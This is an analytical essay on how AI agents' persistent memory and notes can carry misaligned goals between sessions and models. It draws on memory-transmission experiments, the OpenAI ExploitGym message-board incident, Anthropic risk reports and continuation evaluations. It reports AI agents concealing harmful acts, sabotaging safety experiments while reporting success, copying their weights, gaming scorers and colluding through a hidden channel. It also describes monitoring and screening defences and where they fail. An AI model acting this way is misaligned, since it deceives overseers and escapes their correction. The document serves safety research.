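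A neutral prompt served as the control, because some models might have taken the misaligned actions anyway. In the bank scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the innocent customer's account in seven of eight runs under each of the two misaligned prompts, and in none of eight under the neutral one. Agents given the neutral prompt could still write whatever they liked in memory, and none of their successors took the misaligned action in any scenario.

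### Why 58% is not a natural frequency

Das and colleagues searched for prompts that worked for each combination of model, scenario and type of prompt. They began with a handwritten prompt and some that had succeeded with other models. A program then wrote up to six rounds of eight variations, using the failed attempts to improve the next round, and stopped once a prompt succeeded in at least half of its trials. The researchers ran the best prompt eight more times to calculate the percentages.

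The extra runs keep lucky results in the search from inflating the figures. But the figures still describe the most effective prompts the search found, in situations built to give the successor a chance to act. They measure what happens after a model has acquired a suitable goal. To estimate how often a successor would act on such a note in ordinary use, we would also need the rate at which models acquire such goals, which nobody knows. If they did so in one session in 100,000, and 18% were the right rate for the rest of the process, about two sessions in a million would end with a successor acting on the note. The one in 100,000 is a guess, and so is using 18% here, because that rate comes from selected prompts.

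Some values-only prompts were also close to instructions to leave a note. In one scenario, the prompt describes an agent that keeps working notes on what each environment allows, because similar environments come up again. The model still had to work out what to write and what its successor should do, but the idea of leaving notes came from the prompt.

The search also complicates comparisons between models. Mistral Medium may have scored 4% because it resists passing on goals, or because the search was bad at finding prompts that would make it do so. Das and colleagues claim only that the behaviour exists. They don't show that a goal acquired in training would lead to the same behaviour as one supplied by a prompt.

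The successor's behavior is perhaps more informative, because nobody gave it a misaligned prompt. When the researchers wrote a misaligned note directly into its memory, most models acted on it about as often as in the full experiment with an explicit goal. So once the note existed, ordinary models with ordinary instructions often followed it.

### Notes that last and notes that fail

A working agent would seldom meet the right opportunity in its next session, so the researchers chose ten pairs of models and scenarios and ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the note and the test, checking after every ten sessions. In eight of the pairs, these sessions added a lot to the agent's memory. Five of those eight kept acting on the note at close to the maximum rate through all 100 sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so almost every time, even though roughly 58 kilobytes of other notes had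 accumulated in memory.

The memory in this experiment made it easy for the note to persist, however. Sessions could add entries but not delete any, and the scaffold loaded every entry each time. A memory that retrieved entries by similarity could have left the note out, and one that was reorganised between sessions could have merged the note with others, dropped it or stated it more forcefully.

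The goal faded in the other three pairs, which involved the most harmful acts of the ten:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had a note about decrypting a set of client keys. The first unrelated session checked the instruction against its environment and flagged it as inconsistent or planted.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had a note about copying its own weights to an outside machine. The eleventh session added a warning to the memory that the earlier entry was a malicious attempt at persistence, and later sessions stopped obeying it.
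- GPT-5 Mini had a note about deleting a backup. No session rejected it openly, but the model acted on it less often as other notes accumulated.

Gemini's warning lasted because later sessions loaded and believed it, just as they did with harmful notes. An agent that reads its notes critically once can therefore protect later sessions that wouldn't have noticed the problem. In terms of R, each session that loads a note may adopt the goal, but it may also stop the goal from reaching later sessions. Stopping it seems more likely when the goal is obviously bad. By contrast, a rule to always present last night's best benchmark result and leave out the bad news looks like ordinary office practice, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still following it after 100 sessions.

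Replacing the model doesn't necessarily help either. In about half of the tested pairs of different models, the successor acted on the note at least as often as the original model would have. In 12 combinations of models and scenario, the successor was more likely to act on another model's note than on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, destroyed a colleague's unfinished work in two of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently tended not to write such notes but readily followed them. A company that upgrades to a more careful model but keeps the old memory could lose some of the benefit of upgrading.

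The successors did not reliably wait for an opportunity, which makes them easier to catch. They attempted the misaligned act in 72% of replays where the opportunity was present and in 32% of those where it was absent, for instance because a monitor was still running. In 53% of the successful runs with an explicit goal, the successor's visible output didn't mention what it had done. Several of the goals included keeping the act out of reports, so some of this concealment came from the note. Claude Opus 5 did not conceal the act in any of its 12 successful runs.

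Das and colleagues also tested two defenses operators can use against such notes, screening them and removing the memory tool, but neither stopped the notes entirely.

### Goals that change on the way

The two-session experiment ends when the successor acts, so it doesn't measure whether the successor would write a new note (w in the formula). Without w, we can't calculate R from this experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues did measure repeated transmission, but they used ideas they had bred to spread.

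In their "virus chain", two agents can exchange messages during a short session. The scaffold then wipes both contexts, so an idea survives only if the agent has written it into its files. An infected agent then meets a new one, and the chain continues for up to ten such steps. A language model wrote the original ideas and improved them over several generations, keeping those that spread best.

Some of the ideas spread along the whole chain, but many changed. A message about American dominance started as a claim that AI agents owe their existence to American technology. Several steps later, it had become a document about agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. A message about the superiority of AI over humans turned into an offer to write monitoring scripts while waiting for instructions. Agents restated the message in their own words, usually in a form they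 found more acceptable, and mixed it with the helpful personality in their default instructions. The content changed less when agents copied messages word for word.

In at least one of these chains, the share of agents that picked up the idea didn't fall as the original content disappeared. So a note can spread while the goal in it is lost. If R is 2 but only 40% of new notes preserve the goal, the goal's own R is 0.8, and it will disappear even as the notes multiply. Mallen's argument depends on the goal itself surviving, and an agent that cares about a goal for its own sake would presumably word its notes more carefully than one passing on something it merely finds interesting.

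The researchers also placed one infected agent in a team of six working on a software project. Affection for whales spread easily, and a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started writing software to interpret whale calls. Harmful ideas generally spread less easily. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune to a message about AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model were not. Even successful messages rarely spread through the team when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who would have had to pass the idea on. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune.

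The teams running on Gemini 3 Flash count against the commenter's prediction. Some of these agents abandoned their task and discussed how to "purge" colleagues who hadn't converted, and in one case they recorded in memory that they were disguising their activity as routine maintenance. A search can evidently find text that makes this model scheme. The prediction holds up better for the Claude and GPT models in the same test, the models the commenter had named. The notes in Das and colleagues' experiment made newer Claude and GPT models take harmful actions, but each note called for one particular act, far short of a general plan to gain power.

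Models have also shown a few signs of writing to their successors outside these experiments. Das and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4 that left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and OpenAI models that put unauthorised instructions in their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. These models tried to influence later sessions, but to estimate R we would also need to know how often those sessions complied and wrote the instructions down again.

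### Grok and "MechaHitler"

Mallen's 2026 post gives a real example of spread. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X, and for a period in 2025 it often called itself MechaHitler. Mallen interprets this as a stray character trait that spread through the internet during deployment.

Grok's posts could influence its later replies if those posts, or users' posts about them, ended up in its context. They would then work like the examples in the experiments on in-context learning. But a badly worded instruction or an update to the model could also make thousands of replies go wrong at once, without any of them influencing another. The two cases would look much alike from outside, and we would have to know what was in Grok's context for each reply to tell them apart. Mallen mentions the episode only briefly and doesn't examine this.

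The episode also fits his main argument poorly, because a chatbot that repeats an offensive name in public isn't pursuing a long-term goal or hiding anything. At most, Grok illustrates unplanned spread, in which a model continues a pattern it finds in its context.

### The message board at OpenAI

Investigators have far better records of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The agents ran in separate sandboxes and were not supposed to communicate. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated on OpenAI's premises, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the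 rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Accounts of the channel differ in detail. Das and colleagues describe it as an internal package registry that the agents had turned into a message board. Wijk and colleagues examined the messages, which were the names of directories that agents had created in the cache of Artifactory, the internal repository from which they installed software. Some messages went elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that this part of the cache held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in Artifactory. It became both a memory and a chat tool because separate agents could write to it and read from it, though nobody had designed it for either use.

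The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Of the benchmark's programs, its creators estimate that 30% to 40% can't be broken into in the intended way. Three hours after the request, 53 agents were posting on the board.

The following morning, a new agent appeared with the same task and much more of its budget left. The founder handed over its work and sent its notes. The new agent organised several large projects, all meant to fool the software that would score their tasks, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent. The handover closely resembles the one in Mallen's argument, because an agent that couldn't finish a project left it to another that could take it further.

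Habits spread through the board as well. One agent created a personal mailbox for replies, and nobody used it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and this time the practice caught on. At least one agent copied it deliberately after looking at someone else's mailbox. On 13 July agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had written them. A later group of agents, who discovered the board after that date, learned to sign entirely from the messages earlier agents had left there.

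Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They ran risky experiments near the end of their budgets, knowing that only others could use the results. One agent promised to take part but then hesitated until another pressed it to keep its word. The board clearly changed what these agents did, in ways that hurt their work on their original task.

It is less clear that the board gave them a new goal. Analysis software examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had received an assignment or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most were looking for a way to pass their own tasks, as they had been before finding the board. The messages supplied a target and the means to attack it. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught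 the agents to collaborate in some settings, so their willingness to help may have come from their weights.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. At least one saw that others were acting maliciously and stayed out of it. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and more than 90% of them joined. These figures are approximate because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and relied on AI agents that made mistakes.

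We can't calculate R from the board's growth, because many agents found the board while looking for ways to cheat, without anyone recruiting them, and OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Most of the agents were running at the same time, so the incident is better evidence about spread between agents than about spread over months of sessions.

OpenAI also unintentionally tested what happens when someone erases the notes. Agents were already leaving messages in Artifactory on 26 June. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which wiped the old messages. It restarted its experiments the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, a group of agents had set up a new board. About five hours later, the agent with the impossible task started the main board without knowing that the other one existed.

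As far as anyone knows, no message survived the wipe, so the new agents must have reinvented the practice. Researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Mallen argues that memory makes a rare disposition common, but here the disposition to cheat and to look for help was common from the start. The notes made the agents that shared it far more effective, and erasing the notes set the agents back by about two days.

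## What a learning agent does to alignment testing

OpenAI's message board could not have appeared in a test where each agent starts with an empty memory and shares no storage with the others. Many safety tests work this way. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ToolEmu, whose 144 test cases for agents each start with an empty memory. Other tests supply a memory that the testers invented. After release, the same model works inside an agent whose memory comes from its own history, so a good test result may not apply to the agent that people use.

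### Three questions about alignment

Let v(y) be 1 if an output y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In the notation used earlier, a pre-release test with a starting memory M_0 estimates

test risk = average of v(π_θ([x; M_0(x)])) over the testers' tasks

After t updates to its memory, the deployed agent's risk is

risk at t = average of v(π_θ([x; M_t(x)])) over the users' tasks

The weights θ are the same in both. The tasks differ, and so does the memory, because the update rule has built M_t from what the agent has done so far. There are then three separate questions to ask:

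1. Is the model aligned, meaning that it behaves well across the contexts it may receive, including contexts with bad notes in them?
2. Is the agent aligned now, with the memory it has today?
3. Will the agent stay aligned as it goes on updating that memory?

The answers can differ. The office agent may run on a careful model and still skip approval because of a note. Deleting the note fixes this for now, but the agent may write it again if users keep rewarding speed. A careless model could also do well in an office whose notes tell it to ask first.

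An ordinary pre-release test covers a small part of the first question. To answer the second, testers would have to copy the agent along with its memory and test the copy. The third is harder because the memories don't exist yet. Researchers can run an agent through simulated work, as Zhao and colleagues did for over 800 tasks, or try to predict from the update rule what the agent will save.

### What a sample of sessions can miss

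Even if deployed sessions were just like test sessions, rare events would be a problem. If a share p of sessions write a harmful note, the chance that n test sessions include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent writes such a note in one session out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 sessions then has about a 9.5% chance of containing one, while ten million sessions after release would produce about 100. The testers would need roughly 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they run 10,000 sessions and see none, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would produce about 3,000 harmful notes in ten million sessions.

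Companies do deal with rates this low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that sometimes broke rules to get past technical obstacles. Anthropic's monitoring of real use found that the model was also dishonest about this, or made it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. A random sample of 10,000 completions would have had at most a 2% chance of containing such a case.

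Testers, however, search for misbehaviour deliberately rather than sampling at random. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the same model, automated investigators ran about 2,300 investigations, most involving many conversations, and steered the model towards situations where it might misbehave. A search like this can find rare behaviour in far fewer runs than the formula suggests, if the testers think of the right situation.

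A learning agent's bad behaviour may depend on a memory that nobody has written yet. Suppose agents with six months of saved work write harmful notes in one session in 1,000, and agents with empty memories never do. A million test sessions with empty memories would then produce no harmful notes. Running more tests helps catch rare behaviour only if the tests include the conditions that produce it.

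Anthropic partly addressed this by including real use in its testing. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review, released it to staff on 24 February, and used records of their work in the assessment it published on 7 April. Those sessions had real histories, but none longer than six weeks. Anthropic accepts that no assessment can cover every deployment scenario, and that a new internal scaffold might bring out behaviour the company hasn't seen before.

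### Why Anthropic expected to notice spread

The April risk report also has a section on what would happen if the tests had missed something. An unusual prompt might make one instance of the model misaligned, and that instance might try to pass its aims to others, or to its own later contexts through compaction. Anthropic gives several reasons to think that people would notice:

- **The channels carry text.** An instance of Claude Code could edit shared code, send internal messages or ask users to post something on social media. Automated monitors read this text afterwards, or employees come across it in their work.
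- **The model can't easily disguise its meaning.** Mythos Preview didn't seem to use encoded reasoning in training, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor can't read.
- **Wide spread means wide exposure.** If a large piece of text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person or safety researcher would probably see it.
- **Early attempts would probably fail visibly.** The first instance to try might not persuade the others, or might make them misbehave in an obvious way.

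Anthropic admits that it monitors the open internet less closely. But few people had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought the model lacked the care and strategic skill to secretly plan a way around the safeguards.

The point about exposure is the most convincing, but its strength depends on how many sessions load the bad note. Suppose someone reviews 1% of sessions and always recognises a bad note. If the note reaches 300 sessions, the reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing it. If it reaches five, the chance is about 5%. Review is therefore likely to catch a note that spreads widely, but not one that only a handful of sessions load before one of them does something serious. Anthropic applies the argument mainly to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair.

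Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic argues that a model inclined to attack would probably do so more than once, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. If each of n sessions attacks independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This chance is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% for large n. So at least about 63% of the time, the model would attack either never or more than once.

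Shared memory weakens this argument, because sessions that read the same notes aren't independent. One session could attack and leave a note discouraging the others from attacking. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the weights or prompts to discourage later attacks, and a memory file that the scaffold loads every time has much the same effect as a prompt.

### Mallen's criticism, and other companies' reports

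Mallen thought Anthropic's analysis was largely good and agreed with its conclusion about Mythos Preview. His main complaint was that the rest of the report ignored the analysis. The overall assessment assumes that the model's motivations at the start of deployment will remain representative after later updates.

Mallen also expects the argument to stop holding eventually, because it relies heavily on the model being bad at long-term planning and stealth. He considers two replacements and doubts that either is enough. The first is that earlier models didn't spread misalignment, so a slightly better one won't, but the improvement in ability is what would make spread possible. The second is that a misaligned instance would try to spread its misalignment at a bad moment and get caught. Mallen replies that an instance with no good opportunity may not try, in which case attempts would be concentrated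 where they can succeed. He grants that an instance whose goals concern only its present task might take more risks, since it can't wait for a better chance.

He found less in other companies' documents. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model assessed the overall risk of losing control but didn't mention spread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had useful evidence, for instance on monitoring, but didn't discuss spread either. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had no substantive analysis of losing control, although Google DeepMind had acknowledged concerns about "goal drift" in a general safety paper.

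Anthropic was interested in the subject before Mythos Preview. Its February 2026 risk report and its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 each have a section with nearly the same title as the one Mallen praised.

### Risk reports after the summer's incidents

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, from very low in February. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

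The August report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a given context. This definition suits a learning agent well because the agent's notes are part of its context. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which occurs across so many inputs that testing should reveal it, from context-dependent misalignment, which occurs only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects context-dependent misalignment to cause little harm, but is less confident about this.

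Memory can turn context-dependent misalignment into pervasive misalignment. Suppose an unusual task leads one session to write a bad note, and the scaffold loads that note into every later session. Misalignment that was limited to unusual tasks can now appear in any session, but the tests for pervasive misalignment were run before the note existed. thezvi objects to the distinction between context-dependent and pervasive misalignment for a different reason, which is that the narrow condition could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

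Mallen had suggested that Anthropic add spread between sessions to the routes to disaster that it assesses. The August report covers eight routes, including sabotage of safety research and a hidden deployment inside the company. Spread isn't one of them, though it could contribute to most of them.

thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it expects. The company didn't realise that some of its cybersecurity tests had let models onto the real internet until it reviewed old runs, prompted by the events at OpenAI. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it says it has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so coverage must have been narrower before. The message board at OpenAI is a warning here too. OpenAI's safeguards weren't the ones Anthropic was relying on, but the case shows that a channel can be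 readable without anyone reading it in time.

After its own incidents, Anthropic added pre-release tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These tests should catch a repeat of the summer's failures, but they are less likely to catch a failure that depends on what an agent has written in its notes since being tested.

### Tests that begin after the misbehaviour

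In a continuation evaluation, the tester deliberately gives the model a transcript in which an agent working on a realistic task has started to misbehave, for example by quietly weakening a safety experiment. The model takes over from there, as though the transcript were its own earlier work. A judge records whether the model continues the misbehavior, stops or reports what happened, and whether its output matches its reasoning.

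This design largely avoids the problem of rare events. If only one session in 100,000 starts to misbehave, nobody can measure what happens next by waiting for such sessions to occur. But a few hundred planted transcripts are enough to estimate how often a model continues misbehavior that has already started. In the formula for spread, this rate corresponds roughly to a, the share of sessions that adopt a goal they find in a note.

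The Mythos Preview system card includes results from an unnamed outside tester, who used the models as research agents in a simulated AI company. Mythos Preview never sabotaged safety research when its context contained no sabotage. When the transcript already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, and a later version in 7%. An ordinary test, with no earlier sabotage in the context, would have scored both versions at zero. The system card's table covers the early version and two released models.

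| Model | Continued the sabotage | Output at odds with reasoning, among those that continued | Mentioned that it might be a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (early version) | 12% | 65% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% | 3.9% |

The middle column may matter more than the first, because an agent whose reports hide its sabotage is harder for a reviewer to catch than one that continues openly. It can also leave its successors a misleading record. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all cases in which the model both continued and gave output that didn't match its reasoning. This share is about 7.8% for Mythos Preview and 0.15% for Opus 4.6, a roughly fifty-fold difference, though the Opus figure probably rests on a handful of cases.

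Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness, because a model would have to start sabotaging research before it could be in such a context, and Mythos Preview hadn't done so unprompted. That is less reassuring for an agent with shared notes than for a model that works alone with no memory, because one session can start the sabotage and another can continue it, even on a different model.

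The number of sessions that misbehave depends on how often a session continues what a harmful note began. Suppose again that ten million sessions produce 100 harmful notes, and that 50 later sessions load each one. At a rate of 7%, 350 of those 5,000 later sessions misbehave, compared with 150 at 3%. This estimate applies a rate measured on transcripts to notes, which may be more or less persuasive. In September 2026, a researcher working with AISI was building a broader evaluation to fill this gap, using contaminated summaries, memory files, shared code, messages from other agents and web pages.

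### Histories that models recognise as planted

All this assumes that the model believes the planted history is its own. The tester asked the models to distinguish real sessions from ones made with the continuation test's software. Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 74% and Sonnet 4.6 68%. The models rarely mentioned a test unless asked, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

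Suspicion could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks a tester planted the sabotage may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test will then understate the danger. It may instead decide, as Mythos 5 did in the cybersecurity incidents, that it is in an exercise where nothing it does can hurt anyone, and continue the sabotage. The test would then overstate how often the model continues sabotage in a setting it believes to be real.

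Real transcripts are more convincing, but a transcript that is natural for one model may be unusual for another. In another test for the system card, Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 continue from there. Both repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6. The size of the gap between them depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

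Testers can also leave the history in the agent's files and let the agent find it. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads in its system prompt that it has worked on a research project for two months. It then reads old messages in which it objected to an experiment where the team planned to remove the parts of a model's internal activity linked to introspection. The project leader had overruled the objection and restricted where the agent could post.

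Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In one run, it replaced the data that controlled the removal with zeros, so the training appeared normal but changed nothing, and then it reported success. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most sometimes intervened openly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11 of its 20 runs.

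Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so voicing suspicion made little visible difference, though the numbers are very small. The scenario doesn't show how much the invented past contributed, because that past also contains the dispute the agent was reacting to. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario by searching for failures, mainly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using it to rank models. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same dispute, one in which the agent remembers making the objection and one in which a colleague made it.

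### When memory's faults look like the model's

If a learning agent misbehaves after release, its developers have to work out what to repair. In an agent with no memory, the fault is usually in the current session. *MemTrace* (2026) explains that in an agent with memory, the fault may come from an entry the agent wrote, changed or deleted long before, which makes the step that went wrong hard to find.

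Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose reports to its board start to include customer numbers, against its own privacy rules. The company retrains the model, and the problem disappears for a while. It then returns because retraining doesn't remove the cause, a document in the agents' shared memory that is written to look like an official policy and tells them to include the numbers.

The researchers produced 64 failures of this kind and ran three existing methods for finding the cause on the records. One method identified the model as the cause every time. Another identified the model in 32 cases and memory in the other 32. The third returned "ambiguous" for all 64. Even on ordinary failures, the same methods are right only 53.5% of the time.

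Ahad and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish the two causes, since a truly misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. This limits what developers can learn from the logs, but they have other ways to find the cause. In 59 of 65 cases, the main model they tested cited the planted document in its written reasoning as grounds for including the numbers, so anyone who read that reasoning would have had a very good lead on the cause.

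Developers can also look for the memory entry that caused a harm by removing entries and re-running the task. The researchers removed entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, until the harm stopped. This identified the right entry in 21 of 24 cases and wrongly flagged none in 14 harmless cases. In the three misses, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because its earlier outputs had filled the memory with similar language. The method would also fail on the misfiled TPS report, because if either of the two notes were deleted, the agent would still follow the other to the wrong folder.

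*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that the mistake also affects users. If an agent presents an outdated preference from its notes as just the way it behaves, the user doesn't know there is anything to correct.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and blame memory for a fault in the model. For instance, wiping OpenAI's message board did not remove the agents' disposition to cheat. Developers can check which is at fault by running the same model with a clean memory and a different model with the old memory. Sometimes the failure will need both the model and the memory, as when GPT-5.6 Sol seldom wrote harmful notes but readily followed other models' notes. It is then not useful to ask which one is to blame, and developers can fix whichever is easier.

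### Updates that each pass a check

A company could also test an agent after every change to its memory and keep only the changes that pass. The agent may still drift towards misalignment, because harmful changes that the test doesn't detect will stay in its memory.

Suppose the office agent saves 100 lasting notes a month, an average of two are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones. Then an average of 0.2 harmful notes get through each month, and the chance of at least one getting through is about 18%. Over a year, an average of 2.4 get through, and the chance of at least one is about 91%.

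Whether checking again would help depends on why the reviewer missed them. If the reviewer missed them by chance, rechecking the whole store would catch 90% of the remainder and leave 0.24 on average. If the reviewer passed them because they read like normal office practice, the same reviewer will pass them again. Hundreds of clean checks could then provide hardly more reassurance than the first one did.

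None of this shows that the drift would be towards misalignment, since notes could get slightly better or worse at random. Harm would build up only if bad notes had some advantage over good ones, as a note about skipping approval does because it saves time. The evidence so far is mixed. The loss of safety that Zhao and colleagues measured mostly levelled off. Ahad and colleagues also ran agents for 20 sessions without the planted document, while the agents' ordinary outputs built up in memory. These agents ended about 14% safer than they began, measured by whether an output included a forbidden identifier. But the study used small models, and 20 sessions is a short period of use for an office agent.

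A better test would run an agent for many months and use one set of checks to approve each update. Researchers would reserve a second, quite different set for use only at the start and the end. If the agent kept passing the regular checks but did worse on the reserved ones over time, it would have drifted in a way that checking each update misses.

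## Resets, readable memory and other safeguards

An agent's memory lets it drift after release, but people can also repair that memory. Anyone with access to the agent's notes file can find the instruction to send TPS reports to ./Reports/Shared and correct the folder, whereas a trained network has no line that a developer could delete to remove one bad belief.

### The argument from readable beliefs

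In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that people can find out what a language agent is trying to do by reading its files. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5 and kept files of observations, reflections and plans. The software around the model determines how the model uses each kind of sentence, so the model treats a sentence filed as a plan as a plan. A less capable AI could also search the files for plans to gain power, and people could then disable the agent.

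Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the objection that the model inside the agent might develop its own goals. They answered that the model's weights don't change in use, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information about the plan in the agent's memory, where that information "would not be secret".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also roughly estimated the benefit. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had given probabilities for four claims about human-level AI: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems will meet inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that this will permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that such an outcome would be a catastrophe (0.95). Their product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents justify cutting the first and third figures tenfold and halving the second, which lowers the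 product to 0.05%. More modest cuts lower it to 1.9%. The cuts are judgments, so the results mostly reflect how much weight they put on readability.

These safeguards depend on the stored text driving the agent's behaviour, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues replaced saved notes with padding, attack success rates returned almost to their starting levels, so the notes had caused most of the change. But when Zhao and colleagues studied damaged notes, agents often overlooked or misread condensed ones, so reading such a note may reveal little about what the agent will do. The agent's behaviour also depends on its weights, which nobody can read as they would a text file.

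Some of the argument's other assumptions are out of date. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that the model doesn't know its outputs are steering an agent, and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic's memory tool now comes with an instruction to check the memory directory first, which indicates to a model using it that a later session will read what it writes.

### Screening notes before the agent saves them

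Another model can also screen a memory that people can read. Das and colleagues tested this in their two-session experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the text of each note that the misaligned agent wrote and dropped any note it classified as adversarial. When the first agent's prompt contained an explicit goal, the share of runs in which the successor carried out that goal fell from 58% to 27%.

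The screen worked better on plainly harmful goals, where success fell from 48% to 14%, than on goals that were wrong only in context, where it fell from 68% to 40%. It also reduced success more often than it eliminated it. On average, models succeeded at least once in 16.3 of the 20 scenarios without the screen and in 12.3 with it.

A screen that misses many notes can still stop a goal from spreading. In the earlier example of four offices with a pooled memory, each harmful note led to two new ones on average (R = 2). If a screen reduced R in the same proportion as it reduced successful runs here, R would fall to about 0.6 for plainly harmful goals, and they would die out. For goals that are wrong only in context, R would fall to about 1.2, and they would keep spreading, though more slowly. These estimates are rough because the researchers had selected prompts that worked well.

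The difference between the two kinds of goal shows a limit of any screen that sees only the note. Agents in two offices might each save the line "Refunds under $50 no longer need a second signature." In one office, the finance director changed the rule that morning. In the other, the agent inferred the change after two refunds went through unsigned. Because the notes are identical, a reader who sees nothing else must either keep both, including the mistake, or drop both, including a useful fact. If one note in five with that wording is wrong, even a perfect reader of the text will misjudge at least one in five. A more intelligent screen can't recover the missing information from the sentence, because it is in the director's message and the office's rules.

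One remedy is to keep the evidence alongside the conclusion, which also has a practical benefit. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or condense their records mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to condense. But full records take up more room, and Xiong and colleagues' agents copied mistakes from them.

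Agents can also check their notes when they use them. Xie and colleagues compared their correction tool with a simple instruction to read memories critically. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in the first round, averaged over nine models.

| Defence | Questions | Tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| Instruction to be critical | 55.5% | 72.3% |
| Correction tool | 38.3% | 68.5% |

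The tool helped much more on the questions, where models could also check notes with a web search. This fits the point about missing information but doesn't test it cleanly, because memory seemed to cause few of the failures on those tasks. Most models also got worse at identifying misleading entries as the rounds went on.

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that scores each retrieved memory for risk before the agent acts, and has GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite any memory that scores above a threshold. Rewriting could save the useful part of a note that a simple filter would discard. The best threshold depends heavily on the tasks, and was 0.033 on one set and 0.093 on another. Lin and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become less reliable as an agent's memory changes, because bad entries start to look normal beside the behaviour they have produced.

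### Removing the memory tool

An operator can also give up on memory altogether. Das and colleagues compared this with screening on 156 pairs of model and scenario.

| Condition | Runs in which the successor carried out the goal |
|---|---|
| Memory, no defence | 71% |
| Memory, with each note screened | 34% |
| No memory tool | 11% |

The last figure isn't zero because the file system still carried over from one session to the next. The first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions, nearly as often as it had written to memory. Attempts failed mostly because the successor had to come across the file and open it during unrelated work. The effect of removing the memory tool varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had passed on goals in 15 scenarios with the tool and in none without it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash lost only one of its scenarios. The researchers reused prompts they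 had developed for agents with memory, so searching for new prompts might have raised the 11%.

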